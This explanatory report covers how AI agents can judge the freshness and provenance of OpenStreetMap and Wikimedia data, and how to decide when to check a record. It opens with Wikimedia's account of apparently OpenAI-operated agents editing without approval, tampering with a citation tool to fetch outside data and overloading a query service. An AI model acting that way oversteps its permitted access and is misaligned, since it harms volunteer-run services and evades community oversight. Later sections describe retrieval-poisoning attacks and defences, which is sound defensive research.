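On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published a statement about activity by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. According to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), none of the edits appeared on pages visible to general readers, and "almost all" were tests in sandboxes, where people practise editing. Some headlines gave the impression that the agents had rewritten Wikipedia, which the statement doesn't support.

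A few other edits changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation called these "potentially malicious" and believes the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. They also tried and failed to do this with Etherpad, a note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. Wikipedia allows bots if their operators disclose them and get the community's approval, but nobody had sought approval for these agents. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data, or had used its sites to coordinate with one another.

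OpenAI said it appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard. The statement shows that agents can write to sites that other agents read without the approval they are supposed to have, but it is not evidence that OpenAI's agents planted false facts. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, quotes the foundation's concern that agents might "make misleading edits at scale", which is a warning rather than a finding.

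The agents may have done more damage by reading Wikimedia's data than by editing it. The Wikimedia Foundation said their heavy crawling and querying "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the Wikidata Query Service in May. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the foundation's complaint that such traffic adds costs and can block human visitors.

### How the May outage made Wikidata's answers stale

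The Wikidata Query Service works from its own copy of Wikidata, which a program called the updater keeps current. Engineers describe what went wrong in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026):

1. On 7 May, scrapers (programs that collect data in bulk) began to overload the service's database, and many users' queries timed out.
2. The database has a safeguard that rejects requests when it is too busy. It rejected the updater's requests too, so new edits to Wikidata stopped reaching the copy.
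3. As the copy fell behind, another safeguard slowed down requests to Wikidata itself.

The May outage lasted nearly four days. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). That delay was more than 120 times the ten-minute limit after which an earlier incident report, Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025), treats data as stale.

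For an agent, the stale answers were more dangerous than the timeouts, because a timeout shows that something is wrong, while a 20-hour-old answer can look like any other. If an editor had corrected a hospital's address in the morning, an agent could still have received the old one that evening.

The engineers didn't find the cause until 11 May. They had based their first limits on a sample of one request in 128, which missed one of the scrapers, and they identified it only when they examined the service's full logs. In their account, they blame "aggressive scrapers" and do not name OpenAI. Wikimedia hasn't said whether OpenAI's agents were the scraper the sample missed, as Novaknown points out, so it isn't clear how much of the outage those agents caused.

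The query service can also lag behind Wikidata in normal times. In February 2026, Wikimedia Phabricator listed an open task about deleted Wikidata items that were still available through the service. An agent could therefore find a hoax clinic after editors had deleted it from Wikidata. The Wikimedia Foundation plans to move to a new query engine by summer 2027, according to The Signpost (2026). That may make overloads less common, but the service will still use a copy of Wikidata.

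### Checks for an operator

An operator can't stop falsehoods from spreading to other people's copies, but can limit how long they stay in its own:

1. Record the date of the data, not just the date of the download. A file downloaded today may contain last month's map. Overpass returns the time of its data with each response, and an agent can ask the Wikidata Query Service when its copy last changed. For each stored fact, the agent should also keep the object's identifier and its version or revision number.
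2. Subscribe to changes. OpenStreetMap publishes a file of changes every minute, and Wikimedia offers a live stream of edits. For the clinic trip, the operator should follow everything within the area of the route. A filter that follows only the objects already in the agent's records would miss a new staircase, because it has a new identifier.
3. Recheck stored facts before using them. If cached results expire after 30 days, a correction at a random moment will take 15 days on average to reach the agent. With a one-day limit, the average is 12 hours. The agent can look up the wheelchair tag again just before it books, which costs very little.
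4. Purge facts that someone has reverted, along with anything the agent derived from them. If the false tag led to a saved route, a summary in the agent's memory and a booking for Thursday, deleting the tag alone leaves all three in place. The agent therefore needs a log of which facts it used for each booking.

Reviewers sometimes revert correct edits, so a revert doesn't prove that the edit was wrong. The agent should fetch the current record and, if access is still in doubt, ask the clinic. It should also keep the version number of the correction so that an import from an older dump doesn't restore the false value.

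These lookups add traffic to services that volunteers and donors support. A change feed reduces the need for repeated queries, and operators should label their agents clearly and set sensible request limits. Novaknown reports that during an attack in January 2026, Wikimedia's emergency block on poorly labelled traffic also shut out a user whose program made only two requests an hour. An agent blocked this way might fall back on an old cached answer when it needs a fresh one.

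The operator can measure the remaining delay without planting anything false. It can pick 20 recent corrections to clinics in the city from OpenStreetMap's history, then check every hour whether the commercial map, the search results and the agent's own cache still show the old values. If one source takes three weeks to show corrections, the agent should not use it to confirm a tag that changed last week.

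Model weights need a separate test, because the operator can't purge them. The operator can remove the agent's tools, ask it about facts that editors corrected long ago, and check whether it gives the old values. The operator can then restore the tools and supply the corrected records. If the agent still gives an old value, its memory is overriding the data. The operator should also repeat the test with the wheelchair field empty, to see whether the agent guesses from memory.

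## Using provenance to decide which records to trust

An up-to-date copy of the map can still contain a false wheelchair tag. An agent can assess the tag by checking its provenance, meaning the record of who entered the data, when, from what source, and how it changed. This history is only indirect evidence about the clinic's door.

### What each source records

| Source | What an agent can read | What this shows | What it leaves open |
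|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | Every version of an object, with its account, time and changeset | Which account set the current value, and when | Whether the mapper looked at the door |
| Wikipedia | Every revision and its editor, any restrictions on editing, and on some pages whether an edit has approval | Who changed the sentence, and who was able to | Whether anyone read the cited source |
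| Wikidata | The references, qualifiers and rank of each statement | Where an editor says the value came from, and which value editors prefer | Whether the source supports the value, and whether it is right |
| Overture Maps | The datasets behind each feature, a stable identifier, and a list of changes in each release | Who supplied the feature | Whether the supplier was right |

In OpenStreetMap, finding the origin of the clinic's wheelchair tag takes four steps:

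1. Request the clinic's full history from OpenStreetMap's public interface for programs.
2. Go back from the latest version to the one that set the current wheelchair value.
3. Read that version's changeset for its comment, its source and any objections from other mappers.
4. Look at what else the account has edited.

Suppose the clinic's record has 14 versions, and version 9 changed "no" to "yes" in 2021. If the changeset gives its source as "survey", the mapper claims to have visited the clinic. That is better evidence than "aerial imagery", though nobody had to confirm the visit. The five later versions may have changed only the phone number, so the date of the last edit is less useful to an agent than a check_date tag, which a few mappers add to record the date of their last visit.

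Volunteers also use tools to find errors. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* describes Osmose and Keep Right, which apply fixed rules, and OSMCha, which collects suspicious changesets for review. A changeset that none of these tools flagged may still contain errors that break no rule.

According to Wikimedia Enterprise, Wikipedia administrators protect pages at particular risk of vandalism, such as those on trending subjects. Protection is therefore mixed evidence of a page's reliability, because it limits who can edit the page but is used on pages that are more likely to be vandalized. It also applies to one language at a time, so a hospital's article may be protected in English and open for anyone to edit in Portuguese.

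Some pages use a system called pending changes, which hides a new user's edit from most readers until a reviewer accepts it. The software can also accept an edit automatically if a trusted user made it and the previous version was already accepted, so acceptance doesn't always mean that a second person read the edit. An agent has to request the accepted version, because the latest one may include unreviewed edits.

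### Wikimedia Enterprise's signals

Companies that get Wikipedia data through Wikimedia Enterprise receive much of this information with each article. The service's *Data Model and Data Dictionary* lists the article's protection and number of watchers, the revision's comment, warning tags and revert-risk score, and the editor's account age, edit count and user groups.

An agent can lose some of these fields by choosing a more convenient format. Structured Contents, a version of the feed that divides articles into sections and tables, leaves out each article's protection status and number of watchers. A developer who wants these fields as well has to make a second request.

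Two other scores concern citations. Myung, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023) defined reference need as the percentage of sentences missing a citation, and reference risk as the share of references that are not authoritative. The scores covered six languages, all European, when they were added to the feed in March 2025, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*. Wikidata records have only the revert-risk score.

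These signals can conflict. Wikimedia Enterprise publishes an example from the article on the 2024 Summer Olympics. The editor had nearly two years' experience and 1,632 edits, the page was closed to the newest accounts, and 527 people were watching it. The edit comment described an attempt to simplify one table cell. Yet the model estimated a 72% chance that the edit would be reverted. An agent would have accepted the edit based on the editor's experience but rejected it based on the model's score.

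Combining a revert-risk score with the editor's history isn't straightforward, because the score may already include that history. According to *Machine learning models/Proposed/Language-agnostic revert risk*, one of Wikimedia's models uses the account's age, its number of earlier edits and its number of user groups. An agent that adds its own bonus for an old account therefore counts the account's age twice.

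Wikimedia Enterprise doesn't present its credibility signals as a test of truth, and its *What are Credibility Signals* states that they are not rankings of good and bad edits. Wikipedia works by "verifiability, not truth", so even perfect signals would measure how well an edit meets Wikipedia's standards rather than whether the edit is true.

### Overture's sources, identifiers and checks

Overture Maps combines OpenStreetMap with more than 200 other open sources, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each feature has a sources field and a stable identifier that is meant to stay the same between releases. Each release also comes with a changelog, a registry of identifiers, and "bridge files" that connect Overture's identifiers to the suppliers' own records. If Overture's map shows a footpath to the clinic, an agent can use these to find the OpenStreetMap way behind it and read the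 history of that way.

Overture's quality checks include tests of logical consistency and comparisons between datasets. Overture also relies on feedback from the companies that use its data. This feedback should work well for closed businesses such as supermarkets, because delivery drivers and map users will notice the closure and their reports can lead to a correction. It is less likely to catch a wrong claim about a clinic's entrance, which most visitors have no reason to report.

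An agent can't settle that claim with Overture's place records anyway. Overture Maps' *2026-11-18 release notes* (2026) and the accompanying posts list name, address, phone number, website and operating status among the fields for a place, but not opening hours or wheelchair access. The agent can use the record to confirm that the clinic exists and to find its phone number.

The release files need checking too. According to Overture Maps' *2026-08-19 release notes* (2026), that month's changelog listed 60,060 underwater features as new when there were none. In September, Overture found a fault in the new identifiers for parts of buildings and some other features, and issued a patched release. Overture disclosed both errors itself, but an agent that had stored September's faulty identifiers would still have to replace them.

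A newly added record may describe a place that has existed for years, such as a clinic that opened thirty years ago. The number of places in Overture's data rose from 73.6 million in August to 90.3 million in November, largely because Overture added business datasets or expanded its use of them.

### Signatures and reputations

A digital signature can show where a file came from. The publisher computes a code from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the code with a matching public key. If someone alters a single character, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the key signed this exact file, but it doesn't show that the contents are true. The signature would still be valid if OpenStreetMap signed a file while the clinic's false tag was live, or if a clinic owner lied in a file and signed it. Signatures protect against tampering on the way to the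 agent, which matters when copies pass through several companies.

Reputation measures try to predict whether a contributor's next edit will be good. *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data* describes the usual cycle, in which good contributions raise a person's score, a higher score gives that person more influence, and people with low scores face more scrutiny. A simple score for an account with *s* surviving edits and *r* reverted ones is:

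reputation = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *r* + 2)

An account with no history scores 50%. One with 200 surviving edits and no reverts scores 99.5%.

However, an edit can survive either because it is right or because nobody checked it. A clinic owner could correct 200 misspelled street names and then falsely tag their own clinic, which has steps, as wheelchair=yes. The false edit would come from an account with a score of 99.5%, which would fall only to 99.0% if someone reverted the edit. A patient who opened an account to report the steps would start at 50%.

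An operator can make this harder by counting only edits of the same kind that another person has confirmed. Two hundred street names would then not count as evidence that the owner's wheelchair tags are reliable. But few accounts have any confirmed wheelchair edits, so most mappers would have no score under this stricter rule. Wikimedia Enterprise sensibly holds that a single revision, even by the most trusted editor, can't establish much, and that trust grows only as several people revise the text.

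### Counting origins instead of sources

Several sources that agree are convincing only if they didn't copy one another. Suppose that half of a city's clinics are step-free. A source reports "step-free" for 90% of the clinics that are and for 10% of those that aren't. If one such source reports that a clinic is step-free, the chance that it is right is 90%. If three sources report it independently, the chance is:

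0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³) = 99.9%

If two of the three copied the other, the chance is still 90%, because the copies add no information.

Anyone may reuse community-edited data, so its records are easily copied into other datasets. Overture Maps counted OpenStreetMap as the source of about 98% of the total length of Overture's transport network in the August release. An agent that finds the same footpath in both datasets has therefore usually found two copies of the same record.

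A citation is circular when the cited source took the claim from the work that cites it, so the source only appears to support the claim. Some Wikidata references record only that an editor imported the value from Wikipedia. If the Wikipedia article's infobox takes the same value from Wikidata, the two sites appear to confirm each other, but neither has a source. Circular citation can also occur when a newspaper repeats an unsourced sentence from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the newspaper for that sentence.

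To find out how many origins a claim has, an agent can:

1. List every source that makes the claim, with the earliest date on which it did.
2. Follow each citation, import note or sources field back as far as it goes. The search should end with someone who saw the door or is responsible for it.
3. Treat sources with the same starting point as one.
4. Look for signs of copying where there is no citation, such as identical wording or a shared mistake.

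Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared facts. Two people who visit a clinic separately will both write down the right street name, but they are unlikely to misspell it in the same way. Dates can help show which page is the copy, because an older page can't have been copied from a newer one.

Suppose the agent finds five sources that call the clinic step-free:

| Source | Where the claim came from |
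|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap | A mapper's edit in 2021 |
| A travel app | OpenStreetMap |
| A directory of clinics | OpenStreetMap, judging by the same misspelled street |
| A Wikidata item | The directory |
| The clinic's website | The clinic |

There are two origins, the mapper and the clinic. If the mapper took the information from the clinic's website, there is only one.

The clinic also has an interest in the answer. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes a system that checks how a page's publisher relates to the question, then passes the page on, adds context, excludes it or sends it for review. The paper fairly notes that an interested source isn't necessarily wrong. The clinic wants patients, but it also knows its own door better than anyone else. The researchers did not test whether their system improves an agent's final answers.

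Sometimes a record traces back to an unfamiliar website. Wikipedia's list of reliable and unreliable sources covers only a few hundred sites in English, and programs can't easily read it. *WikiSignals.org* offers information on more than 70,000 sites, including their domain registration dates. A recent date might have raised doubts about the site that Ron Stoner created to support his invented championship. However, *WikiSignals.org* is unlikely to cover a small clinic's website.

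### Holding back new edits

An agent can also wait before it uses a new edit, so that volunteers have time to find problems. In the earlier example, 90 of each day's 100 false edits last an hour and 10 last 30 days, which leaves about 304 live at any time. A one-day hold blocks the 90 short-lived edits, but the other 10 stay in use for 29 days after the hold ends. The hold therefore reduces the number of falsehoods the agent could meet by less than 5%, to 290.

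Even that result depends on how the operator designs the hold:

| Rule | False edits in use at any time |
|---|---|
| Use the live map | 304 |
| Use the map as it stood a day ago | 304 |
| Use the newest value that has lasted a day | 300 |
| The same, but accept reverts at once | 290 |

A copy that is always a day old doesn't help, because every false edit appears in it a day late and stays just as long. Under the third rule, correcting a long-lived false edit also takes an extra day, which cancels the day gained at the start. Accepting reverts immediately avoids this delay, but it also lets vandals get a false edit accepted immediately by presenting it as a revert. For example, if a patient has corrected the clinic's tag to "no", the owner can "revert" it to "yes".

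A longer hold removes more false edits. If reverts are exempt, a week's hold would leave 230 false edits in use, and a 15-day hold would leave 150. But a hold also delays true edits, which are far more common. If 0.2% of edits are false, as Mapbox once estimated, 100 false edits a day come with 49,900 good ones. A one-day hold would delay all the good edits to remove about 14 false ones. Most of the good edits make no difference to a patient's trip, but if only one in a thousand concerned something urgent, such as a broken lift or a closed path, the agent would be missing about 50 urgent updates at any time.

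Holding selected edits makes more sense. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers use the revert-risk score to decide whether to take the latest edit or wait for the next revision. The next revision may come within the hour on a busy article but could take months on a small hospital's article. Mapbox's *A Look at OpenStreetMap* describes a system that quarantines suspicious changes until someone verifies them. Such a review can fail, as it did with the New York slur.

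For the clinic trip, the operator could hold changes from "no" to "yes" and immediately accept changes from "yes" to "no", because a false "yes" does more harm than a false "no". A competitor could exploit this rule to divert patients, so someone should still review a sudden run of changes to "no".

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *RADAR*, describe a more gradual kind of hold for systems that search the web repeatedly. RADAR keeps its previous answer and weighs it against new documents. If *π* is its earlier confidence in the answer and *L* is the average support from the new documents, its updated confidence is:

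*πL* / (*πL* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *L*))

If the prior confidence is 90% and the new support is only 20%, the result is 69%, so the old answer keeps considerable weight even after a search that mostly fails to support it. This helps if the new documents are false, but it makes the agent slower to correct its answer if the clinic has replaced its ramp with steps.

### Limiting the influence of any one source

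Another approach accepts that some sources will be false and limits the damage each can do. The best-known example is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call "isolate-then-aggregate". It works like this:

1. Divide the retrieved passages into groups. The default is one passage per group.
2. Have the language model answer the question from each group separately, and drop any answer of "I don't know".
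3. Extract the keywords from each answer, counting a word only once per answer however often it appears.
4. Keep the keywords that occur in enough answers, and have the model write a final answer from those words alone.

An ordinary system puts all the passages into one prompt, so one false passage can influence how the model processes the others. RobustRAG generates separate answers from the passages, so a false passage can affect only one of those answers.

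The guarantee is easiest to see with a multiple-choice question, where the system counts one vote per passage. Suppose an attacker replaces the lowest-ranked of ten genuine passages with a false one. Of the nine genuine passages left, six lead to the answer "steps", two to "step-free" and one to neither. The false passage can give "step-free" a third vote, but "steps" still wins with six. In general, the result is safe if the winner's lead among the genuine passages is greater than the number of false ones. This holds whatever the false passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works.

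Xiang and colleagues tested this defence on 100 questions from each of several datasets, using attacks in which one passage in ten was false. With no attack, the Mistral-7B model answered 69% of short questions about recent news correctly without the defence and 71% with it. They could prove that the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, so 38% is a guaranteed minimum for accuracy with the defence. Under one particular poisoning attack, accuracy was 72% with the defence and 16% without it.

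The models are old and small, but the voting argument doesn't depend on the model. The defence took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system. When five of the ten passages were false, the guarantee fell to zero.

Keywords lose information in longer answers. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, avoid this by selecting whole documents. Their system answers the question from each document, checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and finds the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results. The language model then reads that set in full. Shen and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contained hidden instructions to give a false answer:

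| System | Accuracy with no attack | Top result attacked | Tenth result attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the ordinary system's accuracy when there was no attack. The paper reports similar trends for documents that contained false facts instead of instructions. Its main proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are false and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes.

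Shen and colleagues treat search rank as a sign of reliability because search engines have fought manipulation for two decades, while Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can influence it. Xiang and colleagues have the better argument for community-edited data, since a vandal who adds a false sentence to a hospital's Wikipedia article benefits from the article's existing rank. The method in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) has a related weakness. It multiplies each document's search score by a reliability score, and if the reliability score is assigned to a whole website, true and false wheelchair tags from OpenStreetMap get the same one.

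*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares combinations of documents. It converts each combination into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. Its guarantee holds only if more than half of the combinations are free of false documents. For example, ten documents make 45 pairs. If two of the documents are false, 28 pairs are free of false documents, which is enough. If three are false, only 21 pairs are, and the guarantee fails even though 70% of the documents are genuine.

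On one dataset with 20% of the documents poisoned, PRA-RAG answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%. Its guarantee limits how far false documents can shift the numbers that represent the retrieved text, which is weaker than guaranteeing a correct final answer. *GuardRAG* (2026) focuses on efficiency, filtering documents before the model answers without any extra model calls.

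### When most sources share an error

These methods all rely on a majority, so they fail when the majority is wrong. An attacker may struggle to plant six false pages out of ten, but ordinary copying can easily produce that many. Suppose that six of the ten passages about the clinic repeat the false OpenStreetMap tag. The other four contradict it. Two come from the clinic's website, which mentions the steps, one is a patient's review and one is the city's access survey. The false claim wins by six votes to four, although all six votes come from one tag and the other four come from three separate sources.

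An operator can reduce this problem by grouping passages by origin. RobustRAG's standard method groups neighbouring search results, but the voting argument holds for any groups that don't overlap. With one group per origin, "steps" wins by three votes to one. Grouping by origin works only if the agent has traced the copies correctly, and it leaves fewer votes to count.

Outdated information is harder to deal with because independent sources can all be out of date. If the clinic moved its entrance last month, nine pages written in good faith may describe the old ramp and one may describe the new steps. ReliabilityRAG would discard the only correct page because the other nine agree. A voting system should therefore compare observation dates before counting answers, and should not treat a recent report as an error just because no other source agrees with it.

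These methods work only when the agent has several sources to compare. An agent that looks up the clinic in OpenStreetMap gets a single wheelchair tag, so it first has to find other evidence, such as the clinic's website, a dated photograph or a phone call.

### The cost to newcomers and thinly mapped places

Most clinics in a well-documented city may have other evidence to support a record, but clinics elsewhere may have none. Suppose an agent will use a wheelchair tag only if at least two of three independent sources cover the clinic's entrance. In a large European city where each source covers 80% of clinics, the agent could use the tags for about 90% of them. In a region where each source covers 20%, it could use the tags for only about 10%, even if the records there were just as accurate. Patients in that region would lose most of their options because few people had written about their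 clinics.

Restricting the agent to approved sources has a similar effect. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off between trust and coverage, in which a service can choose sources that it trusts, but those sources won't cover every question. For example, a health ministry's register may be an excellent source for a clinic's address but contain nothing about its door.

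Holds also work less well where there are few volunteers, because a day's delay helps only if someone checks the edit in that time. In a town with two active mappers, a false tag will probably get through the hold unchecked, and a true correction will still arrive a day late.

Rules based on reputation put most of the burden on new contributors. *Extension:ORES/AbuseFilter variables*, part of the documentation for Wikipedia's software, warns that revert-risk scores may be biased in the same way. In a thinly mapped region, a larger share of the people with local knowledge are likely to be new contributors. If agents ignore their edits, a resident who reports the clinic's steps will see no effect and have less reason to report anything else. The agent would then keep relying on older accounts, including those of people who traced the buildings from another continent.

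Asking newcomers for evidence is better than ignoring them. *Reference Check AB Test Analysis* describes a trial in which Wikipedia's editing software prompted people to add a source for new text. With the prompt, they were 2.2 times as likely to publish an addition that had a reference and survived for 48 hours, and 4.2 times as likely on phones. The share of additions that other editors reverted fell by 8.6%. The trial doesn't show that the additions were true, because a plausible falsehood with a poor source could easily survive for 48 hours. But a source gives an agent something to check besides the age of the account.

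An operator could ask for similar evidence about the clinic. If a passenger reports steps at the door, the agent can request a dated photograph and, with permission, pass it to local mappers. In a region with almost no other records, that photograph may be the first independent evidence about the entrance.

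## Deciding when an agent may act on a record

When an agent has gathered what evidence it can about the clinic's entrance, it still has to choose between sending the taxi and checking further. Four quantities matter:

- *q*, the chance that the record is wrong
- *L*, the loss if the agent acts on a wrong record
- *d*, the chance that a check reveals the error, if there is one
- *k*, the cost of the check

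Acting at once has an expected loss of *qL*. An agent that checks first pays *k*, and it still acts on a wrong record if the check misses the error, so its expected cost is *k* + *q*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking first is therefore better when:

*q* · *d* · *L* > *k*

This assumes that the agent can avoid the whole loss once it finds the error, for example by booking another clinic, and that the check never raises a false alarm.

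The rule is a simple case of what decision theorists have called the value of information since the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, used the same idea to decide when an agent should question its user. Their method weighs the value of a question against the burden of asking it. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and burden, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. A common alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, but that threshold doesn't change with the stakes, and 90% confidence may be enough for a guessing game but too little for a diagnosis.

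The agents in that study estimated their own probabilities. A language model has no good way to estimate how often a city's wheelchair tags are wrong, so for the clinic trip the operator should supply *q* from a survey.

### The clinic trip in two cities

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Arriving at a door with steps costs the patient $100 in fares, time and a missed appointment. Reading the clinic's website costs $0.05. A phone call costs $3, including the delay, and reveals 80% of errors. Websites in the poorly mapped city have less information about access, so they reveal fewer errors there.

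| | Well-mapped city | Poorly mapped city |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that wheelchair=yes is wrong | 3% | 20% |
| Chance that the website reveals an error | 30% | 10% |
| Expected saving from reading the website | $0.90 | $2.00 |
| Chance of error if the website raises no doubt | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| Expected saving from then phoning | $1.70 | $14.69 |
| Next step | Book | Phone |

The agent should read the website in both cities, because this saves far more than the five cents it costs. If the website raises no doubt, the chance of error falls to *q*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *qd*), and the agent applies the rule again with this new value. A $3 call is worthwhile only in the poorly mapped city. If the receptionist there confirms the entrance, the chance of error drops to 4.3%, which is still twice the chance of error in the other city without a call.

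A call can settle more than the entrance. Suppose that in the well-mapped city there is also a 4% chance of unmapped steps between the drop-off point and the door, a chance the operator can estimate from how completely the map records steps. If the receptionist would mention the steps half the time when asked, asking saves another $2.00. A single call about both the entrance and the steps is then worth $3.70, so the agent should phone in that city too.

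For the entrance alone, a call breaks even when the chance of error is 3/(0.8 × 100), or 3.75%. The hypothetical survey that found eight wrong tags among 100 had a confidence interval of 4.1% to 15.0%. That whole range is above 3.75%, so the operator could decide to phone without paying for a larger survey.

A check may not be worth its cost even when the record is very doubtful, because *d* is tiny. The agent therefore needs a second test, for whether the trip is worth the remaining risk. Let *B* be the benefit of a successful visit compared with the patient's best alternative. Booking is better than declining if (1 − *q*)*B* > *qL*, or:

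*q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If *B* is $20 and *L* is $100, the limit is about 17%. The agent can book in the poorly mapped city after a reassuring call. If nobody answers, the chance of error stays at 18.4%, which is above the limit, so booking outright has a small expected loss.

### When someone has chosen the record

An average error rate is the wrong *q* if a vandal or a business decides which records are false. In the earlier example, deliberately false tags affected 0.4% of the city's wheelchair=yes clinics but 10% of the agent's bookings. A phone call saves $0.32 at the first rate, which is too little to justify making it, and $8 at the second.

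The usual *d* may also be wrong, because a clinic owner who falsified the tag may be the person who answers the phone. If the call then has only a 10% chance of revealing the steps, it saves $1, and the agent needs evidence that the owner doesn't control. It could ask every passenger after the trip whether the entrance was step-free. The first passenger would still be stranded, but the answers would probably prevent this by the tenth trip.

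An agent can also choose a plan without knowing *q*. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) values a missing fact by its minimax regret. The agent considers how each plan would turn out if the fact were true and if it were false, then finds the plan whose worse outcome is least bad. Suppose the nearest clinic has a doubtful tag, while an earlier passenger has confirmed the entrance of another clinic that costs $6 more to reach. Going to the nearest clinic could lose $100, while going to the confirmed one could waste at most $6. The agent should choose the confirmed clinic, and checking the doubtful tag would be worth no more than $6.

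This method treats a remote possibility like a likely one, so an agent that always used it would send many patients further than necessary. It suits records that someone has a reason to falsify.

### From booking to declining

The agent's easiest option is to book at once, which is reasonable when the chance of error is below the limit and no check is worth the effort. The next easiest is to look for an independent source, using provenance to avoid counting the same mapper's claim twice.

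If doubt remains, the agent can ask the clinic about its door, or ask the patient how serious a mistake would be. A patient who travels with a companion and a portable ramp may manage one step, which lowers *L* without changing *q*.

Bai, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *MapSatisfyBench* that a map agent should first use what it already knows and ask only about what it can't otherwise resolve. For example, it can infer that someone who has just arrived by train probably has no car. The researchers tested 12 agents on cases drawn from anonymised records of a Chinese map service. The agents generally handled the stated request well but were weaker at meeting unstated needs and at choosing the right tools to look them up.

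Agents also often fail to ask for the facts they need. Tang and colleagues gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which only a simulated human colleague knew certain facts. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan on 58% of the tasks, and the worst on 98%. When the models received all the facts at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were unworkable. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that affected the best plan.

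The colleague in these tests answered only questions about a specific object, which made the task harder than some real conversations. But the researchers also recorded how people reply. When a plan was wrong, people rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the correct fact 43% of the time. An agent should therefore ask the clinic "Are there any steps between the pavement and reception?" rather than "Is the clinic accessible?"

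When nobody answers, the agent may be able to take a step it can reverse. It could reserve an appointment with free cancellation, or pay the taxi driver to wait until the patient is inside. Suppose that waiting costs $5 and reduces the loss at an inaccessible door from $100 to $40. In the poorly mapped city, where the chance of error is 18.4%, having the taxi wait changes the expected result from a loss of about $2 to a gain of about $4, which makes the trip worth booking.

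The last option is to decline. The agent should then tell the patient that it couldn't confirm that the entrance is accessible, because "the clinic is inaccessible" would be another unsupported claim. Trailforks, a trail map, shows doubt in a similar way. *Hikers Rescued From Medicine Bow Peak Say GPS App Left Them Stranded* (Heinz, 2025) reports that local administrators check the trails that users submit, and that routes they can't verify may still appear in grey.

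### Documented harm from wrong maps

The $100 loss leaves out injury and death, which have also followed from wrong directions. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) collected news reports of 158 serious incidents involving satellite navigation and map apps, in which 52 people died. Missing or incorrect attributes, such as a road's surface or the height of a bridge, contributed to 64 incidents, or 53% of those with an identifiable technical cause. Missing or incorrect objects contributed to only five. The clinic trip carries a similar risk, because the map may show the building in the right place but have the wrong wheelchair tag.

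The news tends to cover fatal accidents more than minor ones, so the proportion of deaths is probably too high. The researchers' categories also don't separate community-edited maps from commercial ones, so the counts can't show which is more dangerous.

The best-documented death involves Google Maps, which a company controls. Philip Paxson was killed when he drove off a collapsed bridge in North Carolina, and his family sued Google. State troopers said there were no barriers or warning signs, according to Fortune (2023). Schoenbaum reports for the Associated Press that a resident used Google Maps' "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to warn that the app was directing drivers over the bridge. Google confirmed that November that it was reviewing the report, but the family claims in the lawsuit that it did nothing more. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit.

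Google Maps showed a trail that didn't exist on Mount Fromme in British Columbia. Within two months in 2023, rescuers retrieved two hikers who had followed it, according to *A Hiker Is Lucky to Be Alive After Following a Fake Trail*. A third hiker had died in the area in 2021, but there is no evidence that the map contributed. Google removed the trail after the rescue team contacted the company. The Miami Herald reports that several people said they had already sent feedback about it.

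The case most closely linked to community-edited data happened in the English Lake District, where a walker on Causey Pike followed a nonexistent path shown in the AllTrails app. Five rescuers needed almost two hours to bring him to safety. Which?'s *Can you trust free map apps?* reports that AllTrails gets its data from OpenStreetMap, but doesn't trace this path to a particular OpenStreetMap edit. The next day, another walker became stranded on a real path after failing to realise from the app how hard it was. OpenStreetMap replied that app makers decide how much detail to show.

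A similar case in Wyoming is disputed. In 2025, rescuers led two hikers off Medicine Bow Peak unharmed, and the hikers blamed AllTrails for sending them into a boulder field. Heinz reports that the company stood by its map and that the sheriff thought the hikers might have confused two routes.

None of these cases involved an AI agent or a proven deliberate falsehood. They show that people follow wrong map data into danger, but an operator can't estimate *q* from them.

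### Errors the agent adds

An agent may process records wrongly even if every record is correct. *GISAgentBench*, the test based on map analysts' questions, gives some idea of how often this happens on long tasks. Six models tested in July 2026 had an average success rate of 23.8%. The rate fell to 15.2% on tasks that involved faulty shapes, such as overlapping or invalid outlines, and to 22.0% on tasks where the datasets used different coordinate systems. An agent can produce a wrong map on such tasks without any error message.

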